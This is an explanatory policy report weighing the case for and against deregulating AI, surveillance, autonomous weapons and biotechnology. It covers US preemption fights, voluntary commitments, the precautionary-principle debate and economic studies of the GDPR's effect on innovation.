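# The case for deregulating AI, surveillance, autonomous weapons and biotechnology, and the case against it

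## What would removing these rules mean, and who wants it?

Technology deregulation is the removal or weakening of legal rules that apply to a particular technology. In the 2020s the dispute over it has centred on artificial intelligence (AI), but similar arguments arise over surveillance, biotechnology and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Some policy researchers, investors and governments hold that these technologies need few or no special rules. Opponents, including many state legislators and safety researchers, think some of the harms would be too large or too hard to undo for society to wait until they occur before regulating.

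The dispute is sharpest in the United States. Congress has passed no general law on AI, but several states have passed their own. The federal government under President Donald Trump has worked against those state laws while asking the largest AI companies for promises. Almost everyone involved wants some law, so it matters which rules a person wants to remove and how.

### Permission, lawsuits and promises

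An advance rule, which lawyers call ex ante regulation, is a duty that applies before harm occurs. In most places, for example, an inspector must approve a restaurant's kitchen before it can serve customers. Licences, tests, audits and compulsory disclosure are also advance rules. After-the-fact enforcement, which lawyers call ex post, means lawsuits, fines and prosecutions once somebody has been harmed, as when a customer gets food poisoning and sues. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges anyone to keep. If the restaurant's owners promised to cut the salt in their dishes by a fifth within five years and missed the target, they would probably face nothing worse than bad publicity.

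Permissionless innovation is the policy that people may build and sell new technology without prior approval, while courts and regulators deal with harms as they appear. The precautionary principle is the opposing policy that a government may restrict a technology that could do serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Most industries operate under a mixture of the two, and the argument about new technology is over the proportions. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued for permissionless innovation for decades. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* he calls the precautionary principle the "mother, may I" approach. Even he would allow some precaution where a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". That standard excludes catastrophes that are merely possible, as most of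 the feared AI catastrophes are.

### How a rule goes away

The simplest way to remove a rule is for the body that made it to repeal it. In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI act that would have given companies that build or use AI systems a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment by software that helps make decisions such as who gets a job). According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement without that duty on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original act was due to take effect. Presidents can move even faster, because they can cancel a predecessor's executive orders. Trump cancelled Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. That order had required companies to share safety test results with the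 government, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law, as the lawyer Allon Kedem explains in *Preemption Explained*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). It is an old tool, and *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee, gives two examples. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, and states may not add their own requirements to the federal ones for medical devices.

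Federal regulators still check medical devices, so preemption there replaces many rulebooks with one, whereas the airline act was meant to leave prices to the market. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that when Congress has displaced state laws, it has typically replaced them with a substantive federal rule. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there.

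A moratorium bars a government from making or enforcing certain rules for a fixed period. When Congress imposes one on the states, it is in effect temporary preemption. Congress considered such a moratorium for AI in 2025 but did not adopt it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the original version would have stopped the enforcement of most state AI laws without supplying a federal replacement.

A rule can also remain law while nobody enforces it, as happened with Colorado's first AI act in its last weeks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to overturn the act, and on 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. The state's attorney general expected the legislature to amend the act, so he held off writing the detailed rules. On 27 April, a court barred enforcement until two weeks after it ruled on a request that xAI had not yet filed. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's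 Major Rewrite Means for Employers* sets out this sequence. The result was a legal gap, which is conduct that no binding rule covers, or that is covered by a rule nobody can enforce.

Something similar happens when an agency loses its staff or a board loses its quorum (the minimum number of members it needs to act). The standard recent example, from surveillance, is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001 to check the government's new powers. The board has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight business. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three Democratic members, which Lawfare noted left one Republican and no quorum.

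Two of the three sued, alleging that the "sole purpose" of the dismissals was to deny the board its quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. A White House spokesman replied that the Constitution lets the president remove people who exercise his executive authority, Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported. A district judge sided with the dismissed members. In July 2025 an appeals court let the dismissals stand while the case continued, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

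The motive for the dismissals is disputed, but their effect is fairly clear. They changed who oversees surveillance without changing any statutory limit on it. In April 2026 the board's staff, working without a full board, issued a report on Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreign targets abroad without a warrant. The staff judged the programme valuable and its compliance improved. They also worried that the FBI might be searching the data for information on Americans too seldom. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) called that emphasis notable for a watchdog that had historically looked for misuse.

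The remaining route is to use a voluntary commitment in place of an existing or possible binding rule. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026, invites companies to submit frontier models (AI models among the most capable of their time) for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Liu (2026) explains in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that the order also forbids any mandatory licence for developing AI. Biden's order required companies to hand over test results. Trump's invitation arguably reaches further, since officials get to examine the model itself, but a company can decline it.

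Outsiders have had trouble judging how well this works. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), a White House meeting with the leading AI companies produced a framework for the reviews, which the government did not publish. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it.

Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing". Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as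 done. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration has since added some detail, including a deadline for an external auditor.

There are precedents for both men's views of where such promises lead. Liu recalls that a voluntary federal cybersecurity framework of 2014 became compulsory for federal agencies three years later, because the White House could hold up an agency's technology budget. The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012 was also voluntary, but no member of Congress sponsored a draft law to make it enforceable. The government had no such control over Facebook's budget. Liu is somewhat optimistic about AI because the government buys a lot of it.

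### Who asks for what

If one puts the proponents on a line from light-touch reform to near-abolition, most of the well-known names bunch at the mild end.

R Street, in Thierer's testimony, asks Congress to override state rules on how companies develop AI but let states punish harmful uses afterwards under general laws. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks lawmakers to check whether existing rules already cover a concern before writing new ones, and to prevent a patchwork of state policies. Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, adds AI education and safeguards on the government's own use of AI. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that venture investors want Congress to regulate how models are built and states to police harmful uses, with disclosure requirements light enough for start-ups. The Trump administration wants a single national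 framework that leaves AI companies "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", a phrase the Cato Institute quotes in connection with a December 2025 order. The most radical techno-libertarians would rather leave a regulator's territory than reform its rules. The investor Balaji Srinivasan, for example, proposes new jurisdictions that people found online and join by choice.

The line is a rough guide. The investors' roadmap contains more new duties than Cato's principles do. It would bar AI services for children under 13 without parental consent, and require written protocols for users who talk of suicide and a short list of published facts about each base model (who built it, when, and for what uses). Thierer would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation more authority and money to oversee frontier models, and he is open to federal transparency requirements. Londono,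 a technology analyst at Cato, says that a light touch does not mean doing nothing. Judging by their proposals, these people want fewer and different rules, made in a different place.

Complete deregulation is harder to defend. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cautions against regulating AI early and recommends that governments build the expertise and legal powers to regulate while holding off on heavy rules for now. But it also points out that nobody seriously argues for letting private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI acquires military uses on anything like that scale, some regulation will follow, whatever one thinks of markets. The paper argues that opposition to regulation usually rests, often tacitly, on doubt that AI will become so powerful. That seems right, and it means that part of the apparent disagreement about liberty is about how powerful AI will become.

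AI developers also hold a range of positions on regulation. By October 2026, the leaders of the major frontier companies were calling for a slowdown and for government regulation, according to Baird (2026) in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. In November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts investigations and subpoenas in Washington, no comprehensive federal law, and even more rules from the states. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, is more hopeful because any bill must survive Trump's veto, so one that passes may regulate only lightly.

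### Whose democracy?

Critics sometimes describe the whole programme as removing democratic regulation. The description is theirs, and proponents reject it.

The critics' case is strongest on federal preemption of state AI laws. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* argues that the choice is between state laws and "essentially zero enduring federal AI law", so preemption would stop the only legislators who have acted. Republicans have objected too. A South Carolina Republican wrote a letter against curbs on state AI laws that nearly 300 state lawmakers signed, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said of his own plans, "We have a right to do this", according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*.

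Proponents answer that an elected Congress or president may also choose fewer rules. Huddleston says it is constitutionally correct for any AI framework to come from Congress, and Thierer complains that the governments of California and New York are setting policy for everyone else. They have a democratic point, because a Texan has no vote in California. Colorado's replacement act passed by 57 to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other, according to LawFuel. It would be odd to call that undemocratic, though the legislators voted under pressure from a federal lawsuit.

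The answer works well for a repeal or a preemption statute, where legislators vote in public and voters can punish them, but less well where the executive acts alone. Congress designed the privacy board to watch the executive on its behalf, and the district judge in that case wrote that a power to dismiss members at will would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The answer is also weaker for a confidential review framework, because voters can hardly approve or reject terms they cannot read.

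### Rules on companies and rules on the state

The privacy board also shows why the four technologies should be considered separately. Rules on AI and biotechnology mostly bind private companies, laboratories and their customers, while rules on surveillance and weapons mostly bind police forces, intelligence agencies and armies. Removing rules can therefore reduce a government's power, as when an AI developer no longer has to test its products, or increase it, as when the police no longer need a warrant.

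Someone who wants freedom from government can consistently favour deregulating AI and biotechnology while opposing the deregulation of surveillance and weapons. Huddleston's proposed safeguards on government use of data and AI follow from the same principles as her objections to a patchwork of state rules. Thierer dislikes precaution but still counts weaponized robots among the genuinely harmful technologies. The opposite combination is also coherent, since a person who trusts the armed forces and distrusts Silicon Valley might want few limits on the military but still require laboratories to hold licences.

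Government and private activity overlap in these fields. Private firms sell personal data and surveillance tools to the police, governments attach conditions to the biological research they fund, and armies buy from the same companies that sell chatbots to the public. The a16z roadmap would have every federal agency adopt AI, subject to usage policies from the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the president's executive office. Those policies would bind federal agencies, but the White House could rewrite them without a vote in Congress.

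## Why should new technology be allowed by default?

Most of the proposals to remove or avoid special rules rest on a general argument for allowing new technology by default, which is older than the dispute over AI. Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) sets out this argument and applies it to taxi apps, home genetic tests and drones. He argues that whoever wants to restrict a technology must make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. He calls permissionless innovation an "aspirational goal", a default from which debate should begin.

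A default matters most when evidence is scarce, as it usually is for a new technology. If neither the company nor the regulator knows how dangerous a product is, the side with the burden of proof will normally lose. Thierer thinks the regulator should bear that burden, because officials cannot foresee what people will do with an invention and the losses from delay are largely invisible. He also argues that early rules tend to preserve old designs and that people adapt to most of what goes wrong.

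### What officials can know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave the classic account of why a central authority knows too little. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone having to collect it in one place. If somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of other users economise on it, though few of them know why. A planning board could not issue the same orders, because the necessary knowledge never reaches it in usable form.

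*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen (2023), takes Hayek's argument much further, claiming that the centre of any centralised economic system "knows nothing". Hayek accepted that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge available, although somebody would still have to choose them. He was arguing against central planning, and the state needs to know less to set a safety rule than to plan an economy. An official can ban lead in paint, for example, without knowing how much paint the country wants. Hayek's argument is therefore strong against a regulator who tries to decide which uses of a technology deserve to exist, but much weaker against one who tests for a particular danger.

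Thierer's main historical example is the internet. In 1982 a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that it was illegal to send messages for commercial profit over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner. The government opened the network to commerce in the early 1990s, and online shops, search engines and social networks followed. The case illustrates well how a ban can prevent things that hardly anyone could have listed at the time, but it is a weaker example of regulation, because the government owned ARPAnet and was setting conditions for the use of its own network.

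Rules can also go out of date quickly. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Their AI example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a state-of-the-art system on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The cost threshold would have made the law too weak, which is not the problem Thierer worries about. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define the covered models and update the definition, so this problem is as much about how to draft the law as about whether to regulate.

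The worry about frozen designs comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom Thierer follows closely. Wildavsky called the demand for proof of safety "trial without error". If a government makes it expensive to try new things, people will keep to existing practice more often and go on suffering from hazards that a new method might have reduced. Established companies often want this outcome, and Thierer quotes a congressman's remark that "the future has no lobbyists". Taxi commissions across America, for example, tried to stop Uber and Lyft.

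Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* that the limits of forecasting are a reason for patience with AI, because the harms people fear may never happen. That is fair, but the same limits apply to a forecast that nothing will go wrong, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to allow or restrict new technology by default.

### The costs of waiting

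The nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat distinguished the effects of a policy that people see from those they do not. Someone poisoned by a new drug can be identified and may take legal action, but a patient who dies because a drug arrived late will probably never know that the delay mattered. In Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint*, Thierer and a co-author blame slow approval of the ulcer drug misoprostol in the 1980s for up to 15,000 deaths.

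They make the same argument about driverless cars. Human drivers killed about 40,000 people on American roads in 2016, and the article cites an estimate that autonomous vehicles could cut deaths by up to 90%. In a model from the Mercatus Center, the free-market research centre where Thierer then worked, a 5% regulatory delay led to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25% delay led to 112,400. These estimates depend on how safe the cars turn out to be, which a review would try to establish. Regulators should still count the deaths a delay could cause when they decide whether to require a review.

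Andreessen extends the point to AI in general. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that his argument about the risks of slowing innovation would have been powerful if he had stopped at the lives AI could save. Instead he added a list of enemies that included "trust and safety" and "risk management". Calling the deaths murder does not help his case either. Deaths from delay are bad for much the same reason as deaths from a hasty release, so choosing between the two requires an estimate of how many people each would kill.

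The manifesto also contains a stronger, less quoted argument. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. If that is roughly right, a delay costs society about fifty times as much as the company loses in profits. Some of the other 98% goes to the company's own customers, and some is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction.

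Some of the alleged losses from regulation are nearly impossible to check. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* warns that aspiring scientists may give up, and that "we will never know what could have been". This both helps and hurts the argument, since a loss that nobody can observe might be enormous or trivial. Economists have tried to measure some of these losses, and the case for allowing new technology by default depends heavily on what they find.

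### Muddling through

Thierer collects old panics to show that people adapt to new technology. The New York Times complained in 1858 that the telegraph was "too fast for the truth", and it later protested against the "Kodak fiends" who photographed strangers. In 1966 Life magazine warned that cheap transistors would let anybody bug anybody. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, privacy advocates objected to its scanning of messages to choose advertisements, yet by 2012 it had 425 million users. People typically resisted a new device, got used to it, worked out manners for using it and then found it hard to do without.

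The pattern is real, but Thierer has chosen technologies that turned out fairly well. His list would look different if it included substances that proved harmful. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) cites a collection of case studies in which governments reacted too slowly to such substances, including asbestos, sulphur dioxide, the synthetic hormone DES and the petrol additive MTBE.

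Some of the adaptation was also legal. Thierer counts an 1890 essay by the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, which demanded a right to privacy, among the camera panics. American lawyers usually trace their privacy lawsuits back to that essay, so this panic helped produce the lawsuits that Thierer himself relies on to deal with the misuse of new devices.

People can also learn by trial and error only if they survive the error. Thierer expects critics to object that something worse might happen next time. He replies that the record of resilience deserves respect, conceding only that muddling through is not always neat or pretty. The record does deserve respect, but most of his examples are gadgets that could embarrass people and were unlikely to kill them.

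### Precaution against what?

Sunstein has a more damaging objection to the precautionary principle than its expense. He separates weak versions from strong ones. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weak version, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, contains a strong version, under which the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". Sunstein regards the weak versions as close to a truism, since people already buy smoke alarms without being sure of a fire.

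He argues that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids every risky step also forbids regulation. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Tight controls on genetically modified crops might prevent ecological damage but might also keep cheaper and healthier food from poor countries. Ground-level ozone seems to cause deaths, but there is evidence that it also protects against cataracts and skin cancer, so a strict precautionary regulator would have to both reduce it and leave it alone.

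Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at one risk at a time. They feel losses more keenly than equal gains, and many assume that nature is safer than technology. Proponents of deregulation cite nuclear power more than any other example. Thierer told the R Street Institute that it is "the ultimate example" of an industry that precaution destroyed. Winter and Bullock, who are not libertarians about AI, think hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented.

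The objections to the precautionary principle succeed against some versions of it but not others. Thierer defines it as a demand that developers prove they will cause no harm, and Sunstein's argument defeats that demand. Andreessen writes that the principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire", which is a fair criticism of the Wingspread Statement but not of the Rio Declaration. It applies even less to the European Commission's guidelines of 2000, under which officials should compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing. Sunstein's argument also doesn't establish that permission should be the default, because inaction by regulators creates risk too.

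### Too early, then too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built factories, customers have come to depend on the product, and change has become slow and expensive. Thierer's advice to wait and see is a reasonable response while the effects are unknown, but it does much less to address the difficulty of changing the technology later.

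Winter and Bullock add that governments are slow to prepare, because recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years. An agency that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately, and may overreact.

The problem is worst where nobody can undo the harm. Sunstein rejected the strong precautionary principle but later defended narrower ones. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The idea comes from finance, where an investor may pay for the right to decide later. A government unsure whether to flood a valley for a dam can wait a year and still flood it, but it cannot recover the valley afterwards. Waiting loses a year's electricity but keeps the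 choice open. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

The word "irreversible" should be used carefully, because time runs one way and every loss is irreversible in a sense. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes the loss of flexibility from the loss of something unique that no payment can replace. The extinction of a species is a loss of the second kind. The bankruptcy of a taxi firm is not, even though the firm is gone for good, because its owners can take compensation and start again.

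Both sides can argue for waiting. Sunstein's argument for keeping options open is a reason to delay a release, but Winter and Bullock point out that regulations are also hard to reverse, which is a reason to delay a rule. The choice then depends on which mistake would be harder to reverse in each case. Colorado's legislature replaced its AI act before it took effect, so a bad law can sometimes be replaced quickly, but the nuclear example suggests that some regulatory mistakes last for decades.

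Externalities weaken the permissive default in another way. Hayek's prices reflect what buyers and sellers know and want, but not harm to third parties, unless a court or a tax makes somebody pay for it. A factory that used ozone-destroying chemicals could please every customer while damaging the atmosphere for everyone else. Winter and Bullock, who believe that new technologies have usually benefited society, note that reversing the damage to the ozone layer took an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol. Andreessen's 2% figure shows that innovation benefits outsiders, but innovation can also harm them, and the innovator has little reason to consider either effect.

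### When a review pays

A simple calculation helps show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a technology would produce benefits worth 10 a year, and a compulsory safety review would delay it by two years, losing benefits worth 20. Suppose the review would also cut the chance of a harm of size H from 8% to 3%. On average, the review would prevent a loss of 0.05 × H, so it prevents more loss than it causes only if H is greater than 400, or forty years of the technology's benefits.

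If courts, insurers or engineers could repair 80% of the harm afterwards, only a fifth would be permanent, and the review would prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 0.2 × H, or 0.01 × H. H would have to exceed 2,000 for the review to prevent more loss than the delay causes. In general, the threshold is the loss from delay divided by the product of the reduction in probability and the permanent share of the harm. The table shows this threshold for a few cases.

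| Cut in the chance of harm | If none of the harm is repairable | If 80% is repairable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 400 | 2,000 |
| 20 percentage points | 100 | 500 |

The thresholds range from 100 to 10,000, although every case assumes the same technology and the same delay. People who agree about the value of liberty or the competence of officials could still disagree about the review because they estimate these numbers differently. Andreessen mostly argues for a higher yearly benefit. If it were 100 instead of 10, every threshold would be ten times higher. Thierer's stories of adaptation are in effect evidence that the repairable share is large, while people who fear catastrophe think H is huge and very little of it is repairable.

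Thierer's two rules for precaution can also conflict. He recommends benefit-cost analysis to decide when precaution makes sense, but he also says that precaution generally makes no sense for harms that are "highly improbable". Suppose an unrepairable harm of 10,000 has an 8% chance of happening, and a review cuts that chance by the same five points. The review prevents an average loss of 500 at a cost of 20, so it easily passes the benefit-cost test. But a harm with an 8% chance is still improbable, so the second rule could count against the review. Sunstein would not dismiss such a harm. He writes that even a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention.

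He also observes that most people would accept a certain loss of $20 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. A government that shares this caution would approve some reviews that the table rejects. But the example assumes that somebody knows a review would cut the risk by five percentage points. In practice this is usually the most disputed number, and a review that only produces paperwork doesn't reduce the risk at all. Calculations like this one also tend to omit harms that nobody can quantify, which biases the result towards release.

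Cost-benefit analysis can fail for the largest harms. Some scholars treat human extinction as an infinite harm, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this logic but doubt that it settles much about AI, because powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Its benefits could therefore be close to infinite too. They add that restrictions in democracies would not stop research elsewhere.

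### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock's own proposal, radical optionality, is meant to avoid the trade-off by keeping the burden of precaution low. They want companies to report safety test results and security measures to the federal government, and to publish their policies for handling serious risks. Auditors would check compliance, and the law would protect employees who report dangers. The government would spend heavily on expert staff, model testing and helping to protect AI systems from theft. None of this would require a company to wait for permission. They say an earlier federal reporting proposal would essentially have meant about five companies sending one email every few months.

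In the worked example, this lowers the cost of the measure as well as the risk. If a reporting scheme cost 0.5 instead of 20 and still cut the chance of harm by five points, it would be worth adopting whenever H exceeded 10. Winter and Bullock think that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth a lot of public money, given the possibility of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

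Libertarians may reply that a government with a powerful tool will start to see reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock concede that this concern is legitimate. They left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them against its opponents, and they rely on elected officials to supervise the rest.

A more serious difficulty is that information does not reduce a risk until somebody uses the powers the government has built up. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. They use the figure to warn against displacing state laws too soon, but it is also a reason to think that an option Congress must exercise may be worth little. Their best answer is the "if-then" commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability. With such a rule, Congress would have to vote only once,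 before the emergency.

### Where the four technologies fall

Thierer's own exceptions to the permissive default cover much of the technology in this report, including weaponized robots. Autonomous weapons fit the argument for that default badly, because death is irreversible and the bystanders a weapon kills had no part in buying it. But there is still an argument that delaying them would do harm. Andreessen lists wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could reduce, and if he is right, some soldiers would die because of a ban.

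In their Communications of the ACM article, Thierer and his co-author also single out police profiling software, because it can violate civil liberties. The harms of surveillance are often probable but modest, nearly the reverse of the catastrophes people fear from AI. A court can compensate someone for a wrongful arrest, but nobody can give a person a new face or fingerprint after their biometric data leaks. Adaptation is also less reassuring here, because if people get used to constant observation and stop complaining, an opponent of surveillance would count that as part of the damage.

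Of the four technologies, biotechnology varies the most in how easily its harms can be stopped. Once somebody notices that a drug harms patients, doctors can stop prescribing it and prevent much of the future harm. But an engineered pathogen could spread by itself after a single mistake, and an inherited genetic change could pass to people who never agreed to it. Thierer himself writes that the case for prudence is easier to make for genetic experimentation and human cloning than for most innovations.

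He has the fewest reservations about applying the permissive default to commercial AI, and for many products he seems to be right. If software that sorts restaurant photographs makes a mistake, somebody can correct it the same day. It is harder to judge whether the default suits the most capable models, because informed people disagree greatly about how likely and how large the harm would be. Reversibility depends partly on how a company releases a model. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one once other people have copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

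## How much does regulation slow innovation?

Most of the recent measurements are of the effects of one law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It sets conditions on how organisations collect, store and use personal data, and gives people the right to see, correct and delete what a company holds about them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. Most of its duties are advance rules, which apply before any harm occurs.

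Economists like to study the GDPR because it has a clear start date and covers so many firms, but that broad coverage also makes its effects hard to measure. Economists usually measure a law's effect by comparing the firms it covers with similar firms it does not cover, before and after it starts (a method called difference-in-differences). The GDPR applies to companies anywhere that handle EU residents' data, so few firms are unaffected. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, lists the lack of a suitable control group among the main obstacles to studying the law. He finds that the literature has largely, though not universally, documented harm to firms. The size of that harm varies widely between studies.

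### The missing apps

The largest estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store quarterly from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared as the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

The apps that were never launched matter more than the ones that were withdrawn. A developer who withdraws an old app already knows that few people use it, but nobody knows which new apps will succeed. If developers could predict success, a costly law would deter only the apps that were going to fail anyway. If they could not predict it at all, halving the number of new apps would also halve the number of hits. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number of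 new apps, which is closer to the second case. Using a model of demand, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of their surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

This is a serious attempt to count the unseen losses that Bastiat wrote about. But Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, point out that Google was removing apps from its store at the same time. It had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it was also removing apps that took sensitive data without a privacy policy. On one day in late March 2018, almost two months before GDPR enforcement began, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar collapse. Its total fell by about 8% before the GDPR and about 10% in the quarters afterwards.

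The objection greatly weakens the figure for departures, but it weakens the figure for arrivals less. Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's stricter reviews and new search method kept new apps away, but arrivals also fell by half in Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. Some other cause, such as a maturing market, could still have affected both stores. Arrivals began to fall well before May 2018, which is equally consistent with such a cause and with developers preparing for the law.

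Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey did not cover developers who had left the business or ideas nobody had started work on, so it probably understates the effect. It is good evidence that the law stopped some products, even if the true reduction was much smaller than half.

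### Costs and profits

The effect looks much smaller in firms' costs. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used a large cloud-computing provider's records on tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021. They compared EU firms with American firms in the same industries, leaving out multinationals so that the American group would be mostly free of the GDPR. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored about 26% less data than the American firms and did about 15% less computing.

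The researchers used these large changes in behaviour to estimate that the law acted like a 22% rise in the price of data. But firms spend more on computation than on storing data, and both are small next to wages, buildings and equipment. The 22% rise therefore increases total production costs by about 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for services and 0.1% for manufacturing. Across the EU industries they studied, that adds up to €18.1 billion a year.

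The estimate covers the running costs of production. It leaves out products that firms never attempted, which the app study tries to count, so both results can be right. A law could barely change the cost of running an existing business and still deter people from starting new ones.

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) uses data on 276,638 patent-holding firms outside the EU to compare profits in industries that sold a lot to European consumers with profits in industries that sold little. Technology firms in the industries that sold a lot saw profits fall by 2.1%, but their sales did not fall. There was no significant effect across the whole sample. The loss at technology firms faded about a year after enforcement began, and most of the extra spending was on one-off items, such as a new computer system. Frey and Presidente do not necessarily regard the relationship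 as causal, because exposure to Europe might coincide with something else that reduced profits.

People often quote a higher number. *The GDPR effect*, Frey and Presidente's earlier account of the research, reported that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% across the full sample. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), still gives those percentages. The published estimate is about a quarter as large and applies only to technology firms, so the 8% figure is out of date.

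### Where the venture capital went

Venture capital is a better guide to new firms, since investors fund companies that have no profits yet. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) summarises a study of technology deals from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. First-round deals, which fund new companies, fell by 17.8%. The decline was larger for ventures that sold to consumers than for those that sold to businesses.

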